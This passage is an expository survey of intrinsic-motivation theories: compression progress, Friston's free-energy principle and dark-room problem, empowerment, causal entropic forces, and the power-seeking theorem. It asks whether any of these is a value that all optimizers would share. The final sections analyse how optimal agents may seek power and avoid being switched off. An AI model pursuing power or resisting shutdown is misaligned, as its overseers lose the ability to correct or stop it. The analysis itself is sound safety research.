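To rule out such cases, Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that faces and the knowledge in books would count but pseudorandom strings would not. He thinks this also describes people better, since even their interest in music and mathematics grows out of bodily experience. The weights have to come from the agent's designers or its evolutionary history, because information theory does not supply them. Agents with different weights will seek different things, and most of what people would recognize as values is in the weights, so the weighted version is a much weaker candidate for an attractor value.

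His other caveat is that people may not discount future rewards the way standard theory assumes. In that theory, a reward of *r* that arrives after a delay *t* is worth *r*γ<sup>t</sup> now, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals discount more like *r*/(1+*t*), which makes them change their minds as rewards get closer. Given a choice between a reward of 6 after four days and 10 after five, someone who discounts this way prefers the 10, which is worth about 1.7 now, against 1.2 for the 6. Four days later the 6 is available at once and the 10 is worth only 5, so they take the 6.

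Schmidhuber holds that someone viewing a painting should look at its parts in whatever order yields the most quickly learnable novelty. In reply, Looks argues that a person who discounts later rewards can't follow the best order, because they will take the quick rewards first. He suggests that people therefore prefer experiences that limit how fast they can be taken in, as films do, even when a perfectly patient viewer could get more from something else.

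In his 2010 paper, Schmidhuber thanks Looks for his comments but does not discuss the encrypted string. He acknowledges that one can always design an environment in which curiosity does harm, but assumes that the real world is "benign enough" for curiosity to be useful. That assumption seems reasonable for a robot exploring a room, but much less so for an agent that can design its own environment and has a reason to fill it with boxes.

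### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent deciding what to study needs to know in advance what it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They want a criterion that self-improving AI systems could use to choose their own training material.

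They append a new object to the agent's compressed history and track the length of the shortest description of the whole as the allowed computing time grows. Each sudden drop in length is a breakthrough. The object may be pure noise or have regularities of its own, but they are most interested in objects that shorten the description of what the agent already knew, as the key from Yudkowsky's box does.

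Effort is measured in bits, where an effort of *t* is the longest time that any program of *t* bits can run before it halts. Suppose the agent has reached effort *t*, and the shortest description it has found is *k* bits long and was found at effort *m*. Of all the strings that would have looked the same so far, about 2<sup>k−m</sup> have no shorter description left to find and about 2<sup>k−t</sup> have at least one. If all these strings are equally likely, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly 2<sup>−(t−m)</sup>, which halves with each extra bit of stagnation. This estimate is only accurate up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length, so it is not very informative for short periods of stagnation. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect the chance of another, whereas many practical methods rely on the size of the latest one.

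The expected gain also depends on the agent's prior over strings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, which they explain using the example of a monkey typing at random. The table shows a case in which *k* exceeds *t* by 100 bits.

| Prior | What the monkey types | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The string itself | About 2<sup>−(t−m)</sup> | About 2 bits |
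| Algorithmic | A program that prints the string | About 99 times higher | About 50 bits |
| Speed | A time limit, then a program | Almost zero | About 50 bits |

Overall, the agent can expect about 2,500 times as much further progress under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior. The Speed Prior gives such a low estimate because it penalizes long running times, and the running times in the theory are far too long for any physical computer.

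Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also tested the idea on three simple systems that can, in principle, compute anything a computer can. A 2-tag system rewrites a string by fixed rules, Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, and Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps, which came to about 120 million programs in the first system, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, average further compression fell as the time since the last breakthrough grew. Expected further compression was again highest under the Algorithmic Prior. Under the Speed Prior it was higher than in theory, especially for Rule 110.

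These experiments support the trend in worlds small enough to search exhaustively, with no program longer than 25 symbols, but they are weak evidence about scientific research or the history of a real agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect biological systems, the weather and some fractals to keep yielding new regularities at every level, so for these a long record of progress would be a better guide than the date of the last success. They have not yet found a formal prior that favors such objects.

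Their criterion does not exclude the box either. An agent that looked only at past progress would expect none from the encrypted string, because its description stays a billion bits long despite any feasible effort to shorten it. But they allow an agent to use what it knows about an object's content, which they compare to choosing a different prior. An agent that built the box knows that the key will arrive, so it would expect more progress from the box than from almost anything else.

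Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suggest that general intelligences, human and artificial, might eventually converge on a shared idea of what is interesting. They offer no argument for this, and under their own definition, what is interesting depends on what an agent already knows and how it learns. Even if they are right, a paperclip maximizer could agree with a physicist about which problems are interesting and still study only those that helped it make more paperclips.

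## Surprise minimization and the free-energy principle

Schmidhuber's curious agent leaves a dark room because it has nothing left to learn there. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from what looks like the opposite of curiosity. His free-energy principle holds that living things keep their surprise low. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) summarizes it as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". The argument starts from what a thing needs to keep existing, not from what a designer chose to reward. If everything that lasts has to keep its surprise low, low surprise looks like a good candidate for a value that all lasting optimizers share.

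### Persistence and low surprise

A living body stays within a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in. A person's core temperature stays close to 37°C for decades, and someone whose temperature moves far from that soon dies. Temperature readings over a lifetime therefore fall in a narrow range, and their distribution has low entropy. Since entropy is average surprise, anything that stays alive has low average surprise, measured by the probabilities typical of its kind.

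This reasoning assumes that the share of time a system spends in a state matches the probability of that state, a condition physicists call ergodicity. Given this assumption, the conclusion is true almost by definition, and Friston grants that it is a tautology to say that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. He compares this tautology to natural selection, where the animals that exist are the ones that were fit to exist. He thinks the principle is useful because it explains how creatures stay in unsurprising states, and in particular why they need perception.

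Surprise in this sense is the improbability of sensory data, not a feeling. *The free energy principle for action and perception*, a 2017 mathematical review, uses the word "surprisal" to distinguish the two. The philosopher Andy Clark, one of Friston's co-authors, gives the example of someone who sees a pink elephant in a room. The person is astonished, but seeing an elephant may still be the interpretation that makes the sensory data least improbable.

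### How free energy bounds surprise

An organism usually can't calculate its own surprise. To know how improbable an observation was, it would have to add up the probability of that observation under every possible cause. Variational free energy is a substitute that it can calculate from its model and its current beliefs:

$$F = D(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)) - \ln p(o) = D(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)) - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(o\mid s)]$$

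Here *o* is the observation, *s* is its hidden cause, *p* is the agent's model, and *q*(*s*) is the agent's current belief about the cause. In the first version, *D* measures how far that belief is from the result of perfect Bayesian reasoning, and −ln *p*(*o*) is the surprise. *D* is never negative, so free energy can't be lower than surprise. The second version uses only quantities available to the agent. Its first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the agent's prior belief. Its second, accuracy, measures how well the belief explains the observation. The logarithms are natural, so free energy is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

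Suppose an agent believes the chance of rain is 0.2, and its model gives wet pavement a probability of 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise. It then sees wet pavement, which had a probability of 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35 nats. If the agent keeps its old belief about rain, its free energy is 1.86 nats. If it updates to the correct probability, 0.69, free energy falls to 1.35 nats and equals the surprise.

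The agent can't lower its free energy any further by revising its beliefs. In this example, it cut its free energy by half a nat without changing its surprise, although *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) describes a system that minimizes free energy as implicitly minimizing surprise. To lower its surprise, the agent has to change its model or act to bring about observations its model predicts. Friston's main addition to earlier theories of the Bayesian brain is the idea that action, like perception, minimizes free energy.

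The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the energy a system can use to do work. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) remarks that, from a physical point of view, it is hard to see why anything would actively minimize it. Friston's free energy is a quantity from information theory that shares only its mathematics with the physical one.

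Writers use the principle in two ways, as a description of things that persist and as an objective for agents. Engineers who work on active inference, the branch of the theory concerned with action, build agents to minimize free energy. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) rejects this use and calls the principle "not a goal or reward but a physical law". In its proposed system, computing units use energy to process data, gain a surplus when they compress and predict it well, and dissolve when their energy balance reaches zero. The units that minimize free energy persist, although nobody gives them that objective.

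This is selection again, and the survivors don't have to want low surprise, just as gazelles don't have to want reproductive fitness. The principle describes a paperclip maximizer that keeps itself running just as well as it describes a bacterium, so as a description it gives no reason to expect either to come to value low surprise for its own sake.

### The dark-room problem

An empty dark room offers almost constant sensations, so a creature that wanted to avoid surprise should find one and never leave. In "Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem" (2012), the information theorist Chris Thornton, one of three coauthors, turned this into a dilemma. If agents attend only to raw sensory data and judge each sensation by how often it occurs, the dullest place is always the best. If they may interpret the data with any model, some model will make any behavior unsurprising, and the principle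 that agents minimize surprise is true by definition.

Friston answers that surprise depends on the model as well as the sensations. Suppose an agent's model predicts light in nine observations out of ten. In a dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each one carries a surprise of 2.3 nats. In ordinary life, with light nine times in ten, its average surprise is about 0.33 nats, so it will leave the room. Animals that evolved in caves expect darkness and will stay. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), natural selection supplies some of these expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration, and experience supplies others. Friston's answer remains the standard reply. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* uses it against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who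 had raised the dark-room objection again.

Thornton objected that this answer is compatible with too many kinds of behavior. He imagined four camera robots at a football stadium that all follow the principle of minimizing surprise but assign probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot expects the sharp outlines of solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a crisper view. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third finds smooth color improbable and wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth expects what people expect at a football match, works out that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

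Friston replied that only one of the possible robots would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select that one. Clark doubted this because a wood has many kinds of inhabitants, each of which avoids fatal surprises in its own way, and he couldn't see in what sense one of them is optimal. He also thought that much of the human mind might come from accidents of evolution and culture that the principle doesn't explain. Clark's example is more relevant to the attractor claim. Even if Friston were right, each environment would have a different optimal agent, and Friston himself said that no "super-model" suits them all.

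### Do the replies smuggle in values?

The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They considered the reply that hunger would drive people out of the room, but hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could perfectly predict growing hunger followed by death. A creature that only wanted to predict its sensations correctly could therefore starve without making an error.

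The remaining reply is that people predict their own behavior, including that they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that Skinner's explanation was either false or so flexible that it fitted anything. Similarly, one could say that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, and then no behavior could count against the theory.

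Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend the theory in *Controlled Optimism* by arguing that organisms make optimistic predictions and act to fulfil them. During a famine, for example, the body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar, which drives the organism to look for food. On their account, whether an organism acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it depends on precision, its confidence in the prediction. A hunger striker temporarily gives a social commitment more precision than the signals from the stomach. A child who thinks she is very good at math but keeps failing tests will eventually revise that prediction. Van de Cruys and his colleagues accept that, on this view, goals and predictions are not essentially different.

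In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone ask what makes a prediction optimistic. The answer depends on what a person wants, since an ascetic's optimistic forecast might be a day of solitary meditation and someone else's a feast with friends. They also describe a "Homeostatic Room", where an intravenous drip and a thermostat keep every bodily reading where it should be. A creature whose expectations were only about its body should settle there for good, but most people would not. Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty, because someone who expects to drink too much tonight may leave most of their cash at home, while the theory implies that the prediction should push them toward the bar.

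Klein agrees with them about motivation. He argues that a theory can fit all of a creature's behavior and still be wrong about how its brain produces that behavior within tight limits on space, speed and energy.

The theory's defenders can answer part of this. Evolution explains why bodies expect sugar and water, and ordinary talk of desires is not obviously better at explaining why people want what they want. But Sun and Firestone are right that people avoid the dark room because their models contain expectations that anyone else would call preferences. An agent whose model contained other expectations would have other goals and would minimize surprise just as well.

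### Agents that only minimize surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents without building in such expectations. At each step, an agent's reward was the logarithm of the probability that its own model gave to the state it had just reached. The model started afresh in every episode and learned only from the states the agent had visited, so familiar states earned higher rewards.

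Berseth and colleagues chose environments where events disrupt the agent even if it does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and a filling board keeps producing new configurations. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly, without dying, and did about as well as an agent trained directly on the game's own penalty for dying. Two kinds of novelty-seeking agent built increasingly varied heaps and played worse over time. In a shooting game, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge fireballs. A surprise-minimizing simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff braced itself at the edge, while the novelty-seeking ones jumped off.

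The agents could also accept surprise in the short term to reduce it later, but they needed help exploring. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the way to a safe room led through doors that moved in each episode. The agent didn't explore well enough to find the room until the researchers added a reward for visiting unfamiliar places, after which it learned to search for the doors. On a moving treadmill, the agent also needed a novelty bonus before it developed a good walk.

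All this depends on the environment. Berseth and colleagues say that where nothing happens unless the agent makes it happen, their agent may find trivial ways to keep its surprise low, and they expected it to do poorly in most Atari games. The safe room in the maze is also a kind of dark room, since nothing there disturbs the agent or gives it a reason to move. So a surprise minimizer without expectations built in from outside does seek out a dark room, though in a hostile environment it has to work harder to reach one.

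Berseth and colleagues then gave such an agent a different goal without altering the algorithm or adding a reward. Before a game of Tetris, they filled the model's memory with pictures of a board they had chosen, a box shape in one case and a checkerboard in another. These boards were now familiar to the agent, so it arranged the falling pieces to resemble them. In *Controlled Optimism*'s terms, the researchers had given the agent an optimistic prediction, and they could have chosen any pattern the game allows.

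### Expected free energy and arbitrary goals

An agent that plans has to score observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference does this with expected free energy, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest score:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]$$

The averages are taken over the outcomes the agent predicts from the plan. The first term is the expected information gain, with a minus sign because more of it is better. In the second term, $\tilde p$ is the preferred distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent "expects" in the optimistic sense.

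In another reply to Sun and Firestone, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that wants low surprise over a long future has to reduce its uncertainty now, so it will leave the dark room to look around even if this brings more surprise for a while. Sun and Firestone replied that nobody had said whether that future lasts a day or a lifetime, and that a terminally ill patient who finally takes a dream trip isn't trying to improve their predictions. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach might not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail.

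Whatever its merits as psychology, the formula has room for any goal. Take any utility function *U* over outcomes and set

$$\tilde p(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>U</sup> over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Then −ln $\tilde p$(*o*) equals ln *Z* − *U*(*o*). Since ln *Z* is the same for every plan, ranking plans by the second term of *G* is the same as ranking them by expected utility. The construction works whenever *Z* is finite, as it always is with a finite number of outcomes. An agent that gained one unit of utility per paperclip in a universe with no limit on paperclips would need a cap.

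Suppose an agent values a batch of paperclips at ln 9, or about 2.197, and a batch of staples at 0. The exponentials are 9 and 1, which normalize to a preferred distribution of 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for staples. One plan is certain to produce paperclips and the other staples, and the agent would learn the same amount from each. Leaving out information gain, the paperclip plan scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the staple plan −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The agent minimizes this score, so it makes paperclips, consistent with the free-energy principle. If the two utilities were swapped, it would make staples.

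The information term can change this decision only if the agent would learn at least 2.197 nats (about 3.2 bits) more from the staple plan. If both utilities were ten times as large, it would have to learn about 32 bits more. In ordinary decision theory, multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it changes how much information is needed to outweigh a preference. An agent with no preferences among outcomes seeks only information, while one with very strong preferences seeks it almost only when it helps satisfy them. Any agent that runs out of things to learn will eventually act on its preferences alone.

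Given an agent's preferences, expected free energy therefore determines how the agent trades information against preferred outcomes. It doesn't determine the preferences themselves, and it rules out almost none, since every utility function with a finite *Z* gives a preferred distribution. If an agent's designers use this formula, the agent will value information for its own sake to some extent. But the formula gives no reason for an agent that already has another objective to adopt this one.

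*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) illustrates both halves of the formula with simulated agents in a maze. The researchers set the logarithm of the preferred distribution equal to an ordinary reward that they chose. For the information term they used "hidden state curiosity", the information each observation provides about the maze's hidden state. They compared this with curiosity about prediction error, and also tested a bonus for varied actions. Including combinations and a baseline with none of these extras, they tested six types of agent and trained 360 of each type under each condition.

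The agent was a simulated duck in a T-shaped maze. A nearby exit on the left always gave a reward of 1. A more distant exit on the right, behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal chance, for an average of 5. In another series, the duck moved through three mazes of growing size in which the better exit changed sides, so it had to unlearn its habits. In half of the runs, walls near the worse exits changed color at random at every step.

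Baseline agents found the best exit least often, and agents with both the action bonus and some form of curiosity did best. The flickering walls hurt agents that were curious about prediction error, as in the noisy-television experiments, and some of these agents went round in circles beside the walls. The walls did not measurably hurt agents with hidden state curiosity. Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error and tested no physical robot, so their evidence that the information term helps exploration is limited to small simulated mazes. The agents were still exploring for a reward that the experimenters had put at the exit.

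### Technical criticisms

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not "bolted on". Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who wrote that letter with Seth, had cast doubt on this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which the letter cites. Once an agent has seen an outcome and updated its beliefs perfectly, they no longer diverge from the ideal ones, and its free energy is just the surprise. Averaged over possible outcomes, this gives the preference term of *G* and no information gain. The information term appears because expected free energy uses the beliefs held before the observation, which amounts to subtracting the expected information gain from the more natural quantity.

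The choice between the two formulas affects whether an agent values knowledge as a means or as an end. An agent that minimized the more natural quantity would investigate only when what it learned could lead to better outcomes, whereas one that minimizes *G* seeks some information regardless. In defense of *G*, Tinker and colleagues cite a 2023 derivation from statistical physics by Friston and others, and describe expected free energy as a possible universal objective for self-organizing agents. But the derivation concerns systems that return to a characteristic set of states, and that set serves as the preferences.

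*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, by Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai (2021), criticizes an earlier step. Friston had argued that if a system has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates its inside from its outside, then its internal states will look as if they were inferring what goes on outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai gave counterexamples to the original mathematical claim and showed that different papers had defined the blanket in non-equivalent ways. They did not claim that the general idea was hopeless. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the observations applied to an early formulation, and used them to discuss which influences between the parts of a system the argument allows.

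Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, objected to using the blanket as a physical boundary. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model that identifies which variables the modeler can ignore. Treating it as the real edge of an organism or a mind requires philosophical premises beyond the mathematics.

If these criticisms hold, it is less certain that everything that persists can be described as inferring the causes of its sensations. Repairing the argument would do little to support the attractor claim, because the repaired principle would still apply to agents with any goals compatible with their persistence. This generality is the important problem for anyone who hopes to predict the goals of a powerful optimizer. The recent literature is divided over whether it is a strength. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* treats the principle as a law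 designers can rely on without specifying any goal, while *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the principle with a theory of consciousness, reports that the main criticism of the principle is its generality.

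## Empowerment and causal entropic forces

Active inference works with almost any preferences, so the preferences have to come from somewhere else. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one utility function that would suit any organism, to avoid designing a new one for each body and task. They noticed that chimpanzees gain from high status, that people and states strive for money and control, and that Othello players benefit from having many possible moves. In each case the gain is the ability to do many different things later. They called this ability empowerment and summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

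### Empowerment as channel capacity

A communication channel turns a sender's signal into a received signal, sometimes with errors. Its capacity is the largest amount of information that the received signal can carry about the original. Klyubin and colleagues make the agent both sender and receiver. It sends a sequence of *n* actions and receives whatever its sensor shows after the last one. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

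$$E = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

Here *a* is a sequence of actions, *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that it leads to the sensor reading *s*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing it. The maximum is over all possible choices of *p*(*a*). If every sequence leads to the same reading, empowerment is zero, however many actions the agent has. If the outcome of every sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

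Suppose an agent on a square grid can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Two steps give it 25 possible sequences, but many of them end in the same place. From a cell in the open it can reach 13 cells, including its own, so its two-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits. An agent that always moves toward higher empowerment therefore leaves the corner, passing through positions from which it can reach 8, 11 and 12 cells, until it is two steps from each wall. It then has no reason to move, because every cell in the open has the same empowerment.

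Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. An agent looking five steps ahead has 5.93 bits of empowerment in the open. An immovable box lowers this slightly in the cells around it because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then also choose where the box ends up. Pushing the box adds nothing if the agent's sensor doesn't register it, so empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. To represent a predator, they suggest giving all of a dead agent's actions the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment then avoids death without a separate penalty for dying.

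Noise doesn't raise empowerment. An agent watching static can't influence the picture, and if a button switches a television to one of 1,000 channels at random, the agent can choose only whether to press it, which gives almost 1 bit of empowerment. A remote control with a working key for every channel gives nearly 10 bits, far more than the open grid. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore ignore the noisy television but might stay beside the remote control. It wouldn't need to press a key, because *p*(*a*) in the formula is used only to measure what the agent could do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that *p*(*a*) differs from how the agent actually behaves.

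In their 2013 review *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani say that the measure isn't designed to make an agent explore, which separates it from curiosity. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has a lot of control over them has no reason to learn more. Their everyday example of empowerment is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They suggest that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation, so it may have produced organisms that "in absence of specific goals" behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. They concede that the evidence isn't conclusive. The hypothesis is also much weaker than an attractor claim, because it only concerns what organisms do when they have no specific goals.

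### Causal entropic forces

Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, and the mathematician Cameron Freer reached a similar idea from physics. Some forces exist only because a system has more possible arrangements in one condition than in another. A stretched chain of molecules contracts because it has many more coiled arrangements than straight ones. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this reasoning to the paths a system could take over the next stretch of time. They counted those paths and imagined a force that pushes the system toward states with more varied paths ahead.

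The causal path entropy of a state *X* is

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

and the force on a system that is now in state *X*<sub>0</sub> is

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The integral covers every path *x*(*t*) that starts from the present state *x*(0) and lasts for the time horizon τ. *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units, and *T*<sub>c</sub> sets the strength of the force. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which the entropy rises fastest. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, or if all positions are equivalent.

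They simulated the force on four simple systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the center.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From upright, the pole can easily swing to any other angle.
- A disk that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it, which freed a third disk trapped inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this to animals using tools.
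- Two disks in separate compartments pushed down together on the handles of a string, which brought a third disk within reach of both. Neither could have done this alone, and they had to time their pushes.

Nobody had programmed these outcomes as goals. They appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough. For the pole, the horizon had to exceed the time it takes to swing through half a circle. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed that adaptive behavior in general might arise from maximizing the diversity of future paths.

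### Criticisms of the causal entropic force

The neurophysicist Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that under the original paper's definition, the force should be zero in its examples. If a system's next state depends only on its present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The entropy of each step comes entirely from random noise, which is the same everywhere in the simulations. Every starting point therefore has the same path entropy, so there is no gradient to produce a force.

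If a particle moves left or right according to a fair coin, ten tosses produce 10 bits of path entropy from any starting point. A wall that ended the walk would lower the path entropy of a particle near it, because the walk would have fewer tosses on average. But Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions, so a particle at a wall still has two possible outcomes at each toss, stepping away or bouncing off. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because a corner reduces the number of places where an agent can choose to be.

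Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation examples, because the entropy of a partly observed path no longer splits into steps in this way, but he thinks they can't explain the particle or the pole. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite. One can replace it with an entropy relative to a reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference motion. If Kappen is right, the simulated behavior comes from some feature of the simulations that the published theory doesn't capture.

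The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), the science writer Philip Ball reports their complaint that the physics is "made up", since real particles don't behave as if they could look ahead. He answers that physicists often explore what would happen under invented laws, and that the idea that systems maximize their entropy production has a history in physics. Davis told Ball that they disagreed partly because they came from different disciplines. Physicists, he said, may like a simple equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, whereas he and Marcus judge a theory by how much it explains or computes.

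Ball at first defended the paper without reservation, but he changed his mind about the publicity after watching a video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video claimed that Entropica's software could make money trading stocks and "reproduce complex human behaviors". Ball wondered whether the software had made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He still thought the paper was modest and interesting.

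Two further points matter more for the attractor claim. First, no known law makes matter maximize its future paths. Salge and colleagues say that attempts to derive even the simpler principle of maximum entropy production from thermodynamics have failed so far. Second, the principle of maximizing future paths need not describe anything an agent wants. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets it as a statement about an observer's ignorance. An observer who knows only that a left turn leads to one destination and a right turn to three, and who treats all four as equally likely, will give a right turn a probability of three in four. This may be a good way to forecast a crowd's movement even if nobody in the crowd cares about having options.

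Causal entropy also counts variety the agent can't control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that a generalized version of empowerment counts only the variety that depends on the agent's action. A raft in a storm may have more possible futures than a boat with a rudder on a calm lake, but the raft's crew can't choose among them. Someone who wants to keep options open would take the boat, so empowerment is the better definition of that goal.

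### The power-seeking theorem

In an interview in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross said it was "conceivable" that causal entropy maximization is a fixed point of self-improvement, so that an AI that keeps rewriting itself would get better and better at maximizing its future possibilities. He gave no argument that it would come to value those possibilities for their own sake. An AI with another goal could also become better at keeping its options open, because that helps it achieve its goal.

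*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves something close to that weaker claim. It studies Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with finitely many states in which an agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward possible. The paper proves that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many worlds in which somebody can switch the agent off have these symmetries.

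"Most" here refers to the ways of shuffling the same rewards among different outcomes. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left path leads to a single final state, such as being switched off, and the right path leads to a room with two other final states. The agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so an optimal agent goes right. Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of shuffling never favors the path with fewer options more often than the path with more.

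Their result is about agents that use their options. An agent that goes right leaves the room by whichever exit has the higher reward and gives up the other. In the two remaining cases, the agent goes left and lets itself be switched off, which is just as optimal. All six agents keep the goals they started with, and none comes to want options for their own sake.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the average success an agent could expect from there over a range of possible goals:

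$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

*V*\* is the total reward that an optimal agent collects from state *s* onward under the reward function *R*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each later step relative to the one before. The subtraction removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The average is over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions, and a state's power depends heavily on that distribution. For example, if every reward function in 𝒟 rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the greatest power.

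Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent can move in one step to any of *k* states and stay there. Its power is then *k*/(*k*+1), the expected value of the largest of *k* such numbers, and its one-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

| States the agent can choose among | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.909 |
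| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.9990 |
| 2,000 | 11.0 bits | 0.9995 |

Going from 1,000 options to 2,000 adds as much empowerment as going from one to two, but it adds almost nothing to the agent's ability to get what it wants. An agent that values options as a means therefore has less and less reason to gain more, at least in a world like this one, while an agent that values empowerment for its own sake has the same reason to double its options each time.

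Later work extends the theorem beyond perfectly optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers decision-making procedures that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing their settings. These include any procedure that depends only on expected utility. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may not hold, because training doesn't always produce a system that pursues its reward. Even if it does hold, power is still a means to the reward.

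### An agent that never chooses

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with ten doors, each leading to a different room. Once it enters a room, the door locks and the agent can do nothing more. From the hall it can enter any of the ten rooms or stay where it is, so its one-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 11, or 3.46 bits. In any room its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore stay in the hall forever, even if a person wants it to enter one of the rooms.

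An agent with almost any other goal would behave differently. If the rewards of the eleven places are random, there is a ten in eleven chance that one of the rooms has the highest reward, and an optimal agent then enters that room on its first move. The hall is a state of high power, but the agent benefits from starting there only by leaving.

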